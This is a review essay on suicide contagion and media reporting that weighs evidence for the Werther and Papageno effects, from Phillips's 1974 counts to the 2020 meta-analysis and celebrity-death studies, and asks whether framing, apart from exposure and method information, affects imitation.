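# Suicide contagion and media reporting: the Werther effect, the Papageno effect and whether framing governs imitation

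## Suicide contagion and the difference between exposure and framing

Suicide contagion is the spread of suicidal thoughts or behaviour from one person to others who learn of them. It can spread between people who know each other, as when a teenager's close friend attempts suicide, or through newspapers, television, books and the internet. Researchers call a rise in suicides after media coverage or portrayal of a suicide the Werther effect. They call a fall in suicides or suicidal thoughts after media stories of people who coped with a suicidal crisis the Papageno effect. The World Health Organization (WHO) and many national bodies have based guidelines for journalists on both effects. Readers in distress can call or text 988 in the United States, and elsewhere can contact a local crisis line, a doctor or the emergency number.

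Either effect might depend only on hearing of the event, or also on how a journalist reports it, such as what the report gives as the cause or whether it makes the death seem like a solution or a loss. Many studies vary exposure and framing at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether framing has an effect of its own.

The word "contagion" comes from medicine, and suicide researchers use it loosely. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Suicide Contagion*, reviewed 340 publications to see what writers meant by it. About 62% meant imitation, a fifth meant a cluster (a group of suicides close together in time or place), and 11% never made their meaning clear. Cheng and colleagues object that equating contagion with clustering is circular, because the closeness of the deaths is then taken as proof that contagion linked them. A badly managed institution or a bad economy can also produce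 a cluster without imitation. They concluded that researchers had shown that suicides cluster and that suicide rates change after major events, but not that suicide passes from person to person.

Later work has not fully closed that gap. In *Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale*, Shaman, Kandula and colleagues (2024) modelled suicide in the United States as a contagious process around celebrity deaths in 2014 and 2018, and estimated large, short-lived jumps in the rate at which suicidal thought and behaviour spread. These estimates assume that contagion occurred, but many people reacting separately to the same news could produce much the same pattern in population data.

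The most recent synthesis of research on contagion among people who know each other is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Gavan and colleagues (2026), which the National Elf Service's *Can You ‘Catch’ Suicide?* summarises. It pooled 59 independent samples with just over a million participants, excluding studies that looked only at exposure through family or the media. People exposed to suicidal thoughts or behaviour in their social circle had 2.77 times the odds of being suicidal themselves. The odds ratio was 3.22 for exposure through friends and 2.21 for peers, with no significant increase for acquaintances. Exposure was not associated with death by suicide. Only seven studies were rated good quality, and most measured exposure and suicidality at the same time, so they cannot show which came first. *A qualitative systematic review of experiences and perceptions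 of youth suicide* points out that friends also tend to be alike and to live through the same troubles, so some of the association may not be due to imitation.

### Werther and Papageno

The American sociologist David Phillips coined the term "Werther effect" in 1974, after Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774). Its hero, who loves a woman engaged to someone else, dies by suicide. The book sold all over Europe. Young men dressed like Werther, and some cities banned the novel because readers were said to be dying by suicide as he did.

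It is unclear how many readers killed themselves in imitation of Werther. Mestas (2023), in *The 'Werther Effect' of Goethe's Werther*, searched digitised newspapers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland from 1774 onwards. The search found 7,473 articles, of which twelve described a particular death that the press linked to the novel. Far more articles discussed a "Werther epidemic". The twelve articles added eight cases to the handful that earlier writers had collected, mostly from old letters. Seven of the eight date from 1835 or later, at least 60 years after the novel was published, though this partly reflects which newspapers libraries have scanned. Historians have since debunked one of the older cases.

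Contemporaries disagreed as well. An observer in Leipzig wrote in 1783 that people had expected deaths in every city every year, and that not one had happened. The editors of a newspaper called the *Reichspostreuter* wrote in 1777 that they could report more cases but would not, out of regard for the bereaved. No reliable suicide statistics survive from the period, so nobody can check whether the rate rose. Mestas concludes that the novel did prompt some imitation but leaves open whether there was an epidemic. Even the claim of some imitation seems a little strong, because the evidence was usually a copy of the book beside the person who had died, or a mention of it in their writing, and unhappy lovers had their own reasons to read *Werther*. Phillips himself conceded in 1974 that nobody had conclusively demonstrated widespread imitation. This doubt concerns the novel and does not affect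 the modern evidence.

Soon after people began to fear that readers would imitate the book's hero, some hoped that a different telling might counter the effect. In 1777, the *Reichspostreuter*'s editors praised the cities that had banned the book but doubted that bans would be enough. They thought the strongest remedy would be a similar novel that denounced suicide, and they wanted someone to write one. By some accounts, Goethe also revised the book for its second edition so that readers would identify less with the hero.

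Papageno, the bird-catcher in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* (1791), becomes suicidal when he believes he has lost Papagena, the woman he loves, but others intervene and he lives. Papers differ on who saves him. *Developing a Suicide Prevention Social Media Campaign With Young People* describes friends who help him learn other ways of coping, while *Suicide on YouTube* describes three elves with a hopeful song. (In the libretto, three boys remind him of his magic bells.) Sisask and Värnik (2012), in *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention*, trace the term "Papageno effect" to Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues, whose Austrian study linked news stories about people overcoming crises to fewer suicides afterwards.

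Because Werther dies and Papageno lives, the names of the two effects contrast different events. Researchers could therefore find solid evidence for both effects without ever comparing two ways of telling the same event.

### Why a story might lead to imitation

Researchers usually propose three mechanisms: identification with the person who died, normalisation of suicide as a response to trouble, and method information.

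Identification means that a reader feels close to the person in the story and comes to see that person's course as a possible one. In *Is the narrative the message?*, Hawley, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2022) distinguish vertical identification, with a revered celebrity, from horizontal identification, with someone of similar age, gender or circumstances. They add that imitation can occur without either. In their review of 56 studies, Sisask and Värnik found that people who died by suicide after a report often matched the person in it in age and sex. *Media effects on suicide methods* describes copying after celebrity deaths and among readers who resemble the person in the news, but seldom after reports about ordinary people. This pattern fits identification well, but greater exposure could also explain it, because a singer's fans resemble the singer more than the general public does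 and also read far more of the coverage.

Normalisation changes what a reader considers acceptable. In one version, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to the epidemiologist Madelyn Gould, a suicide can look like a change in a group's norms and so make suicidal behaviour seem more permissible as a response to severe stress. The psychologist Ladd Wheeler described an older version in 1966, in which someone is already inclined to an act but inner restraints hold them back until they see another person do it without punishment. Admiring coverage might have the same effect. Cheng and colleagues expect shifts in community norms to work more slowly than direct imitation and to reach people who never heard of the original death. If so, a study that follows suicides for four weeks after a news story would miss much of the effect.

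Method information is the detail in a report about how a suicide was carried out. *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism* (2023) describes such details as a shortcut in a vulnerable person's decision, because the person learns of a method or is reminded of one. It cites interviews with survivors of attempts by one method, nearly all of whom had learned of that method from the press. If this mechanism operates, deaths by the reported method should increase. Total suicides would not necessarily increase, since some people may have switched from another method, and counting only deaths by the reported method cannot separate switching from additional deaths.

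The mechanisms of contagion are easy to confuse. *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States* describes a theory in which at-risk readers identify with a celebrity and conclude that suicide is an acceptable way out. It supports the theory with studies showing that people who die after a celebrity's suicide are more likely to use the same method. But the same pattern would appear if readers felt no kinship with the celebrity and had only learned about the method.

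Framing has much more influence over identification and normalisation than over the effect of method information. A journalist can make the person who died seem more or less like the reader, and can present the death as an answer or as a catastrophe. But a report that condemns suicide throughout can still teach a method.

### One death, four reports

The discussion below distinguishes four concepts. Exposure is whether, how often and how prominently an audience encounters a story. Framing is how a writer presents a given event: the wording, the causes, the meaning and the consequences. Story selection is the choice of which events to report. Method information is defined above. In the invented example below, a newspaper reports the same death in four ways (A to D), then replaces it with a story about a recovery (E).

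| Report | What the newspaper prints | What differs from A |
|---|---|---|
| A | A short item on page 12: a footballer, 29, has died by suicide. The writer treats the death as the understandable result of an injury that ended his career. | – |
| B | The same words, on the front page, every day for a week. | Exposure |
| C | The item from page 12, plus a sentence on how he died. | Method information |
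| D | An item of the same length on page 12. The injury is still there, but the writer describes a crisis that could have passed with help, and teammates who miss him. | Framing |
| E | Nothing about the death. Page 12 carries the story of another footballer, who became suicidal after a similar injury, told a friend and recovered. | Story selection |

Only the comparison between A and D tests framing, and it is not a perfectly clean test, because D contains a claim about help that A leaves out. Framing, as defined here, includes the choice of which causes and consequences to mention. Adding a helpline number is less clearly part of framing, because it gives the reader something to do and might work just as well at the end of report A.

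In real newspapers, several features of coverage vary together. An editor who puts a death on the front page for a week will probably also print more about how it happened. Researchers' categories often combine the same features. Hawley and colleagues coded newspaper articles in Toronto as having a harmful narrative if they described a celebrity's suicide, or anyone else's suicide together with the method. An article had a protective narrative if it contained something like a message of hope or an alternative to suicide, and mentioned no suicide or attempt. In the terms of the table, this comes close to comparing C with E. Hawley and colleagues acknowledge that these categories are stand-ins for narrative, which they had to assemble from an older data set. Still, a difference in suicides after the two groups of articles could come from the celebrities, the method details or the absence of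 any death in the second group, even if narrative had no effect.

The same conflation occurs in summaries of the field. Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, introduce the Werther effect through stories that describe methods and the Papageno effect through stories about coping. That contrast mixes method information with story selection. It may be a good basis for advice to editors, who can act on both, but it is weak support for the claim that framing caused the difference.

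### What would count as evidence

Most evidence on the Werther effect comes from ecological studies, which compare whole populations or regions without knowing what any individual saw. These studies usually report a rate ratio, which is the suicide rate after an event divided by the rate expected without it. *Effects of media stories featuring coping with suicidal crises on psychiatric patients* quotes a pooled rate ratio of 1.13 for celebrity deaths, meaning 13% more suicides than expected.

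In an interrupted time series, researchers estimate the expected rate by projecting the earlier trend forward, then compare it with the rate after the event. Arendt and Mestas used this design in *Suicide among soldiers and social contagion effects* to study soldiers after Crown Prince Rudolf, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, died by suicide in January 1889. The design can show that suicides departed from their earlier trend, but it has more trouble showing why, because the death, the coverage and the conversations about both begin within days of each other.

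Rate ratios can also hide how small the change in risk is for any one reader. In a country where 12 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year, about one per 100,000 dies each month. A rate ratio of 1.13 lasting a month would then mean about one additional death per 770,000 inhabitants. Because the coverage does not affect whether nearly all of its readers die by suicide, an experiment that counted deaths would need millions of participants, and it would also raise ethical problems. Surveys of individuals need fewer participants because they ask about suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide, with or without a plan or an attempt), but they have another problem, which is that people who are already suicidal may seek out stories about suicide.

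To show convincingly that framing matters, researchers could compare A with D. Both versions would report the same death with the same length, prominence and method information, and readers would be randomly assigned to one of them. Less suicidal ideation among those who read D would show that framing affects ideation, but researchers would need a further argument to show that it affects deaths. Outside the laboratory, the nearest equivalent would be a difference in suicides between comparable regions after their newspapers gave the same death equal space and detail but framed it differently. If an apparent effect of framing vanished once researchers accounted for the volume of coverage and for method information, that would count against the claim that framing matters.

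Either design also needs a control group that reads about an unrelated topic. Without one, a difference between A and D shows only that one version is better than the other. Report D might do less harm than report A but more than an item about the weather, in which case framing would matter but leaving the story out would still be safer.

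## Suicide rates before and after publicised deaths

In *The influence of suggestion on suicide* (1974), David Phillips made the first national count of suicides before and after publicised deaths. He listed the suicides that the *New York Times* put on its front page between 1947 and 1967, then compared the number of US suicides after each story with the number he would have expected without it.

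### Phillips and the 33 months

Phillips calculated the expected number of suicides by averaging the counts for the same calendar month in the year before and the year after. In November 1965, for example, the front page reported the death of Daniel Burros, a Ku Klux Klan leader. The country recorded 1,710 suicides that month, compared with 1,639 in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966. The average for those two months is 1,652, so Phillips counted 58 more suicides than expected. Comparing November with November removes the seasonal pattern, and using a year on each side removes any steady trend. When a story appeared after the 23rd of the month, Phillips used the following month instead, because he assumed that imitation lasts about two weeks. Using the 15th as the cut-off did not remove the effect.

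Suicides were above the expected number in 26 of the 33 months and below it in seven. If the stories made no difference, 26 or more rises would occur by chance about seven times in 10,000. Most of the rises were small, though. Phillips's table shows about 1,300 more deaths over the 33 months than the nearly 50,000 he expected, a rise of 2.6%. More than a quarter of the extra deaths occurred in two months: August 1962, after Marilyn Monroe died, and August 1963, after the deaths of the publisher Philip Graham and of Stephen Ward, a British osteopath caught up in a political scandal.

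Phillips also checked whether the rise fit the pattern expected from imitation. Monthly figures cannot show whether a particular death came before or after a story, but they allow a rough check on timing. After stories from the first half of a month, 98% of the extra deaths over two months fell in the month of the story. After stories from the second half, 47% did. The rise was also larger where the story got more attention. Phillips found four deaths that made the front page in New York but not in Chicago, and after each one suicides rose more in New York City than in the rest of the country. Grief was another possible explanation, so he looked at the months after eight American presidents died. Suicides rose after five of those deaths and fell after three, which is close to what chance would produce.

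In the best-known of these checks, Phillips grouped the deaths by how many days each had spent on the front page of the *New York Daily News*, then the country's most popular daily. The average rise in suicides was 25 for stories that never appeared there, 29 for one day, 35 for two, 83 for three and 198 for four. This is consistent with a dose-response relationship, but the last three groups together contain only five people, and the four-day group is Monroe alone. Famous people also get more coverage, so the pattern cannot separate the effect of coverage from the effect of fame. The check also measured only the amount of coverage. Phillips expected the kind of publicity to matter too, and predicted more imitation when the person who died was prestigious or resembled the reader, but he left that for others to test.

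### Early challenges

The sociologist Ira Wasserman suspected that the economy might explain the rise Phillips had found, since prominent people may be more likely to die by suicide during a downturn, when other people are too. In *Imitation and Suicide* (1984), Wasserman extended the data to 1977 and at first found the same rise, but it was no longer significant in a model that allowed for season, war and the average length of unemployment. Wasserman then separated celebrities from the other people on the list, who included professors, a police officer and a city councillor, and found that suicides rose significantly in the month after a celebrity's suicide.

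A result that appears only in a subgroup deserves some caution, but later research has mostly supported this one. Sisask and Värnik list a 1990 study in which the sociologist Steven Stack found a smaller rise in suicides after the suicides of people who were not celebrities. They also list a 1993 study in which Stack found that the link held independently of economic conditions.

Studies of television news could test the effect more precisely because they used daily suicide counts. In *Imitative Suicides* (1982), Bollen and Phillips reported that suicides rose after evening news programmes covered a suicide, but not before, and that the effect probably lasted no more than ten days. James Baron and Peter Reiss replied in 1985 that results of this kind were statistical artefacts. Suicides vary with the season, the day of the week and holidays, and a small number of stories can easily fall on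 dates when suicides would have been high anyway. Baron and Reiss moved the events in the data to the same time a year later, when no such story had run, and still found apparent effects.

In *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986), Phillips and Carstensen counted 1,666 teenage suicides in the week or so after 38 national television stories, 7% more than the 1,555 expected after correction for the day of the week, the month, holidays and yearly trends. The rise was greater when more networks carried the story. They noted that it was as large after general or feature stories about suicide as after news of one person's death. If that is right, a programme can do harm without presenting a particular person to imitate, although the comparison rests on few stories.

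Ronald Kessler and colleagues then studied television news up to 1984. Sisask and Värnik report that the group's 1988 paper found no significant association with teenage suicides. The group's 1989 paper, they report, found no reliable association among adults, and found one among teenagers for only part of the period. Kessler (1984) had already shown that an earlier paper by Phillips on soap operas gave the wrong date for eight of its 13 stories, and that the effect disappeared once the dates were corrected. Kessler's news studies may have found little because they looked at national television. The Wilson Quarterly's *Coverage that Kills* summarises a later study by Daniel Romer and colleagues, in which local newspapers and local news programmes accounted for virtually all of the increase in suicides, and national television news for none.

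If newspaper coverage prompts some suicides, the suicide rate should fall during newspaper strikes. A 1967 study by Jerome Motto found no significant change during strikes in seven American cities. His second study, in 1970, found a lower suicide rate among women during a newspaper blackout.

In 2005, Stack counted the results of 55 studies of non-fictional stories, and only 36% of the findings showed an increase in suicides. Reviewers who summarise the evidence in words tend to sound much more confident. In *Suicide and the news and information media*, Pirkis (2018) judged that the vast majority of 56 newspaper studies pointed to an association, and called it consistent and strong.

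Stack's figure of 36% is weaker evidence against imitation than it sounds, because each finding counted as positive or not regardless of the study's size, and small studies often miss real effects. In Phillips's data, the average month had about 1,500 expected suicides. Random variation alone typically moves a count of that size by about 39 in either direction, which is about the same as the average rise he found. A standard significance test on one such month would detect a real rise of that size only about one time in six. If there were no effect, about one test in 40 would show a significant increase. The 36% is therefore consistent with a small effect that many studies missed, and also with an effect that occurs after some deaths but not others. Counting positive findings cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so researchers needed to pool effect sizes.

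### The 2020 meta-analysis

In *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (*BMJ*, 2020), Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, including Stack, reviewed studies that compared deaths by suicide before and after non-fictional media reports, with a follow-up of two months or less. They excluded studies of a single subgroup, such as teenagers, because researchers may report the subgroup in which they happened to find an effect. They also excluded data from before the end of the Second World War and studies of newly emerging methods that were still rare when the coverage began.

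The team found 1,496 separate records, read 143 papers in full and kept 31 studies. They excluded 30 papers because these largely repeated data from other papers, so there is less independent evidence than the number of publications suggests. None of the 31 studies had a low risk of bias, mainly because something other than the coverage might have changed at the same time. The main analyses used the 20 studies with a moderate risk and excluded the 11 with a serious risk.

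| Question | Studies | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Typical follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All suicides after a celebrity died by suicide | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days |
| Suicides by the method the celebrity had used | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days |
| All suicides, for each additional article about suicide in general | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day |

Suicides rose by about 13% in the month or so after a celebrity's death. An earlier meta-analysis of ten studies, from 2012, found 2.6 extra suicides per million people in the month after such a death. In a country where 12 people per 100,000 die by suicide each year, that would be a rise of about 26%, so the estimate has roughly halved with more studies and stricter rules.

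The 13% is an average of quite different results. Individual estimates run from 1.05 to 2.34, and 83.5% of the variation between studies is beyond what chance would produce. The results depend partly on who died. The pooled ratio was 1.17 for entertainers and 1.08 for other celebrities. It was also 1.17 in studies of one celebrity and 1.08 in studies of several, but these two comparisons overlap heavily because studies of a single death are usually about an entertainer. Researchers also choose which deaths to study, and probably pick the ones that seemed to have the greatest impact. For a typical celebrity, 8% may therefore be a better estimate than 13%. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues suggest that 13% may be too low for the most famous people, because some studies included regional politicians whom few people knew.

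Three of the 14 studies concern the actor Robin Williams, and together they carry nearly 30% of the weight. When the team kept only one of them, the estimate fell to 1.10 (1.06 to 1.15). It was also 1.10 when they added the studies with a serious risk of bias.

The celebrity estimate showed signs of publication bias, so studies that found little or no effect may not have been published. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and hardly any reported a null result. The other two estimates showed no such pattern, although a test for it has little power with 11 studies and even less with five. If null results are missing, 13% is too high. The largest studies also found increases, which is somewhat reassuring. The most precise estimate in the set, from 109 celebrity deaths in Japan, was 1.05, with a very narrow interval. An effect therefore seems to exist, but its average size is probably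 somewhat smaller than the usually quoted figure.

None of the studies graded the reports by quality. The 13% figure comes from comparing weeks with a publicised celebrity death to weeks without one, and it averages over careful and sensational coverage in unknown proportions. In the footballer example, that means comparing a month with some mixture of reports A to D to a month with none of them, which cannot show whether A does more harm than D. Researchers have tried to answer that question with other data, by grading the content of individual reports.

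### How much of the rise is due to one method

Researchers counted deaths by the method that the celebrity had used and found 30% more than expected. The figure does not come from comparing reports that gave the method with reports that left it out. Although this rise is larger than 13%, it does not show that method information causes most of the harm. Whether that is possible depends on how common the method is.

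If a country expects 1,000 suicides in a month, a 13% rise means 130 extra deaths. The table shows how many of those deaths would come from a 30% rise in suicides by one method.

| Method's usual share of suicides | Expected deaths by that method | Extra deaths by that method | Change left for all other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 30 | +100 |
| 25% | 250 | 75 | +55 |
| 43% | 433 | 130 | 0 |
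| 60% | 600 | 180 | −50 |

If the celebrity's method usually accounts for a tenth of suicides, most of the extra deaths must involve other methods, and knowing how the celebrity died cannot explain those. If its usual share is above about 43%, the rise in deaths by that method could account for the entire increase, and deaths by other methods may have fallen because some people switched. The threshold is the overall increase (13%) divided by the increase for the celebrity's method (30%), and using the ends of their confidence intervals, it could be from 18% to 100%.

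Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues take the rise in total suicides as a sign that the effect goes beyond learning about a method. The rise does show that people were not merely switching methods. But a report that brings a method to mind might also raise the total, by leading to deaths that would not otherwise have occurred. A rise in one method also does not prove that information about the method caused it, since identification with the person who died could produce the same pattern. The two pooled figures are consistent with both explanations.

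### The null result for general reporting

For general reporting about suicide, the rate ratio of 1.002 is for a single additional article, so its narrow interval is not strong evidence of no effect. Newspapers in a large country can easily print 20 more articles than usual within a short time. If each article multiplies the rate by the same factor, the rate ratio for 20 articles is 1.04 (1.002²⁰), with an interval from 0.94 (0.997²⁰) to 1.17 (1.008²⁰). The data are therefore compatible with anything from a 6% fall in suicides to a 17% rise, which would be larger than the celebrity effect.

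The assumption that the effects of articles multiply in this way is crude, and the twentieth article probably matters less than the first. Still, the calculation shows that the estimate cannot support the claim that ordinary reporting is harmless. The estimate also needs caution because four of the five studies come from Taiwan and Hong Kong, and three looked only at the following day. The studies counted every article that mentioned suicide, without distinguishing a frightening report from an interview with someone who had recovered. If some articles raise the suicide rate and others lower it, the average effect could be close to zero even though framing or story selection matters a great deal.

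### Robin Williams

Researchers have studied the death of Robin Williams in August 2014 in more countries than any other case. Fink, Santaella-Tenorio and Keyes (2018), in *Increase in suicides the months after the death of Robin Williams*, fitted a time-series model to monthly suicides in the United States from 1999 to July 2014 and used it to predict the number from August to December. The model predicted 16,849 suicides, and the country recorded 18,690, which is 1,841 more. The paper reports this as an increase of 9.85%, but that is the extra deaths as a share of the observed total. Relative to the expected number, the increase is 10.9%.

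To check their model, Fink and colleagues made the same kind of forecast for the last five months of 2013, when no comparable celebrity had died, and the predictions matched the actual counts well. This makes it less likely that the excess was an artefact of the model. They acknowledge that some other event in August 2014 could still explain it.

A harder problem is that suicides stayed near the top of the predicted range throughout 2015 instead of returning to their old level. Stone, Jones and Mack (2021) report in *Changes in Suicide Rates* that the American suicide rate rose 33% from 1999 to 2019, so part of the apparent excess could be a long-term rise that happened to speed up in 2014. Fink and colleagues compared their model, which gives 3,586 expected suicides for August 2014, with Phillips's method of averaging August 2013 and August 2015, which gives 3,746. Since 4,003 people died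 by suicide that month, both methods show an excess, of 417 by their model and 257 by Phillips's method. They prefer the model's figure. That seems right if Williams's death kept the numbers high in 2015, but if the underlying trend had steepened, Phillips's average would be closer to the truth.

The extra deaths were concentrated in one method. Deaths by the method Williams had used were 32.3% above the expected number, compared with 3.1% for all other methods combined. His method normally accounted for about a quarter of American suicides but made up roughly three-quarters of the extra ones. This is consistent with an effect of reporting the method and with identification with Williams. The ages of those who died give less support to identification. Williams was 63, but the largest proportional rise was among people aged 12 to 19, at about 21%, compared with about 9% among people aged 60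 and over. The proportional increase was nearly the same for men and women.

Results from other countries were mixed. Studies in Canada and Australia also found increases of about 10% over the same five months. Pitman, Fink and Whitley (2021), in *Patterns of suicide mortality in England and Wales*, used much the same method and found 2,051 suicides where they expected 1,949. The difference was not statistically significant, and they report no evidence of an increase. Suicides were still 5% above the expected number, about half the rise in the other countries, but with so few deaths the study could not reliably distinguish a small effect from none.

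Pitman and colleagues consider several reasons for the difference. Williams may have been less popular in Britain, where one of his best-known films took $0.55 per inhabitant, compared with $0.84 in the United States and Canada. British newspapers may also have been more restrained, but nobody has measured the quality of their coverage, and British journalists criticised one another severely at the time. Suicides also rose in Canada and Australia, even though reporting in both countries had improved. *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States* points out that the American estimate was also made without analysing what the newspapers had printed. Differences between countries are therefore poor evidence about framing in this case.

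The musician Kurt Cobain's death in 1994 is sometimes cited as a contrasting example. A study of the Seattle area, where Cobain lived, found no rise in suicides and a significant increase in calls to a crisis line. Fink and colleagues suggest that restrained reporting and consistent messages about prevention may have helped. This is possible, but the comparison is between one city and a whole country, two very different men, and news coverage twenty years apart. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues rated the Seattle study as having a serious risk of bias.

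### Kate Spade, Anthony Bourdain and later estimates

The designer Kate Spade and the chef and broadcaster Anthony Bourdain died by suicide within days of each other in June 2018. In June and July, the United States recorded about 418 more suicides than a time-series model predicted (95% confidence interval 184 to 652), an increase of 4.8%. The increase was 9.1% among women and 4.1% among men. Suicides by the method both had used were 392 more than expected, while suicides by all other methods combined did not increase significantly.

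Nearly all the extra deaths involved the same method, an even stronger concentration than after Williams's death, so there is little sign of a general effect on suicide independent of method. Newspapers could in principle have framed both deaths perfectly and still passed on the method. These figures cannot show whether better framing would have changed the number of people who used it.

Ha and Yang (2021), in *The Werther effect of celebrity suicides*, improved on the single-death design by studying daily suicide counts around 13 celebrity suicides in South Korea between 2005 and 2018. Their model controlled for weather, stock prices, unemployment, divorce and economic growth, which answers much of Wasserman's objection. Suicides showed no notable change in the ten days before the deaths but were 19.3% higher on average in the ten days afterwards. The rise was 34% among people aged 10 to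 29, with little or no effect among people over 50. Ha and Yang chose deaths that had received heavy coverage, so their estimate applies only to heavily covered celebrity suicides.

They also looked at ten celebrities who had died of illness or in accidents. Suicides did not rise after those deaths, although some received thousands of news reports. This is a much better test of the grief explanation than Phillips's eight presidents. It also shows that heavy coverage of a famous person's death is not enough to produce the effect, and the death apparently has to be a suicide. Because this comparison is between causes of death, it leaves open how much the framing of the reports matters.

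In South Korea, one method accounts for about half of all suicides, well above the 43% threshold. In the ten days after a celebrity's death, suicides by that method rose by 43%, or about eight a day, while total suicides rose by about seven a day. The figures for that method appear to come from the nine celebrities who had used it and the figure for total suicides from all 13, so they are not strictly comparable. Even so, suicides by that method could plausibly account for the whole increase.

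Recent work has not produced a pooled estimate to replace the one from 2020. A 2025 study from a Tokyo emergency centre, *Sex and age differences in the association between routine suicide newspaper reporting*, found no significant link between newspaper reports of famous people's suicides and admissions of suicidal patients. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the study covers one hospital, does not count deaths in the population, and includes people with much less public impact than the celebrities usually studied. *When severe violence becomes a script*, a paper on the imitation of violence that searched the literature up to September 2026, describes suicide as the best-established imitation effect but still relies on Phillips and other older studies for that claim.

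### Modelling suicide as an epidemic

Before-and-after studies measure how many more people died, but they do not describe how the effect spread. Shaman and colleagues tried to describe that spread after the deaths of 2014 and 2018, using a model similar to those for infectious diseases. It divides the population into people who are not having suicidal thoughts, people who are, and people whose suicides others still remember. In the model, someone can begin to have suicidal thoughts for reasons unrelated to contagion, through contact with another person who has them, or through remembering a suicide. Remembering a suicide can also make someone who already has suicidal thoughts more likely to die by suicide.

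The researchers fitted the model to monthly deaths and to weekly calls to the national crisis line, their measure of suicidal thoughts. After Williams's death, the rate at which memory of a death led people with suicidal thoughts to die roughly tripled. The rate at which suicidal thoughts spread through contact with other people rose about tenfold. The rate at which memory of a death led to new suicidal thoughts rose more than a thousandfold. In 2018, the two rates involving memory of a death rose about half as much. All three rates returned to their earlier levels after two weeks, but the number of people with suicidal thoughts stayed high for longer.

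In the model, the thousandfold increase applies to only one of the ways suicidal thoughts can begin, and that one contributes very little in normal times. The chance of suicidal thoughts from all causes together rose far less. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Study Examines Suicide Contagion Following Celebrity Deaths, Opening Avenues for Prevention* nonetheless presents the figure as the increase in the likelihood that a person would begin to think of suicide after the news.

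The model also depends on several assumptions that are difficult to check, including that contagion normally causes 10% of suicides. Shaman and colleagues took this figure from research on clusters among young people, which found shares between 0.8% and 10.3%, so it is near the top of the range. *Background and Rationale* (2024), from the US public health agency CDC, puts the share of American teenage suicides that belong to clusters at 1% to 2%. Shaman and colleagues say that clusters and contagion are different, and their results changed little when they varied the fixed assumptions. The crisis-line data are a bigger concern because news reports about a celebrity's suicide often print the line's number, so calls could rise because more people know where to call, even if no more people have suicidal thoughts.

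The two-week duration is also less certain than it sounds, because the researchers had only monthly figures for deaths and estimated the weekly numbers from them. Much of the information about timing must therefore come from the calls. The model does not include the content of the coverage. Shaman and colleagues suggest that differences in media attention might explain why 2014 and 2018 differed, but a model of this kind would fit the data equally well if people had responded only to how famous the person was.

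### Whether the deaths would have happened anyway

In the 1890s the French sociologist Émile Durkheim argued that imitation has no real effect on a country's suicide rate. At most, he thought, it hastens a few deaths that would soon have happened anyway. If he was right, a rise after a publicised death should be followed by a fall of about the same size, because some people who would have died in later months have already died.

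Phillips looked for a fall in suicides in the months after the stories he studied and did not find one. He concluded that the stories had not merely brought deaths forward by a month or two. He could not rule out that they had brought deaths forward by longer, and thought some of the deaths might have been hastened while others would never have happened without the stories.

Daily data lead to the same conclusion. In South Korea, Ha and Yang found that suicides averaged 19.3% above the expected level over the first ten days, 17.2% over 20 days and 14.1% over 40 days. These averages imply that suicides were still about 11% above the expected level between the 21st and the 40th day. If people had died only a few weeks early, suicides should have dropped below that level by then. In the United States, suicides stayed high for more than a year after Williams's death, although the rising national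 trend could have hidden a fall.

Population data are of little use for testing whether deaths were brought forward by longer intervals. The 2020 meta-analysis left out results from beyond two months, and longer studies would be unlikely to detect the later fall in deaths. If all 130 extra deaths in the earlier example would otherwise have occurred over the following five years, the fall would be about two deaths a month in a country that expects 1,000. Random variation typically moves the monthly count by about 32, so no study of suicide rates could detect a fall that small. Many of the people who died might therefore have died by suicide some years later. They would still have lost those years, along with any chance that treatment or a change in their circumstances would have prevented their deaths.

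## Which features of news reports go with more or fewer suicides

Researchers test whether some reports do more harm than others by recording what each one contains and comparing the suicides that follow. The best-known such study, which Niederkrotenthaler and others published in 2010, gave the Papageno effect its name. It covers articles about suicide in Austria's 11 largest national newspapers from January to June 2005.

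### How the Austrian study worked

The researchers searched for the German words for suicide and found 1,055 articles. They kept 497 after discarding 381 about suicide bombings and others that used the word as a metaphor or mentioned suicide only in passing. They then collected 15 guidelines that the WHO and national agencies had issued for journalists, and turned each recommendation that appeared in more than one guideline into a feature that coders could mark as present or absent. The supposedly harmful features included naming the person, putting the method in the headline and giving a single cause for the death. The supposedly protective ones included a helpline number, an expert's opinion and the correction of a myth about suicide. Two other coders independently read 40 of the articles and agreed with the main coder more than 90% of the time.

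Sensational writing is harder to mark as present or absent, so the researchers measured it by computer. They recorded sentence length, variety of vocabulary and the share of words from a list of 183 emotional terms. They also counted how often an article used words of certainty, such as "undeniable", compared with words of doubt, such as "maybe". Suicidal people often think in all-or-nothing terms, and the researchers suspected that articles written in the same way might reinforce that thinking.

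For each article, they identified the main market, meaning the area where the article reached more than 10% of the population. They took the suicide rate there in the week starting on the day of publication and subtracted the rate from 14 to 8 days before publication. They skipped the days in between because television or websites might already have been reporting the same event. Seven articles had no such market, so 490 remained.

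If four people die by suicide in a market of a million inhabitants in the earlier week and three in the later one, the change is −0.1 per 100,000, and every article that appeared in that market on that day receives the same value. These values are based on small numbers of deaths. The markets had between 362,000 and about 3.5 million inhabitants, and in the smallest a single death changes the weekly rate by 0.28 per 100,000, which is as large as the standard deviation of the changes across all the articles.

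### Four kinds of article

Some features tend to occur together, so the researchers used a statistical method called latent class analysis to sort articles with similar features into four classes.

| Class | Typical content | Average change in suicides per 100,000 | Correlation with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide cases | A short report of a death, often one of several about the same event | +0.03 | −0.08 (not significant) |
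| Mastery of crisis | A person who had suicidal thoughts but made no attempt | −0.08 | −0.11 |
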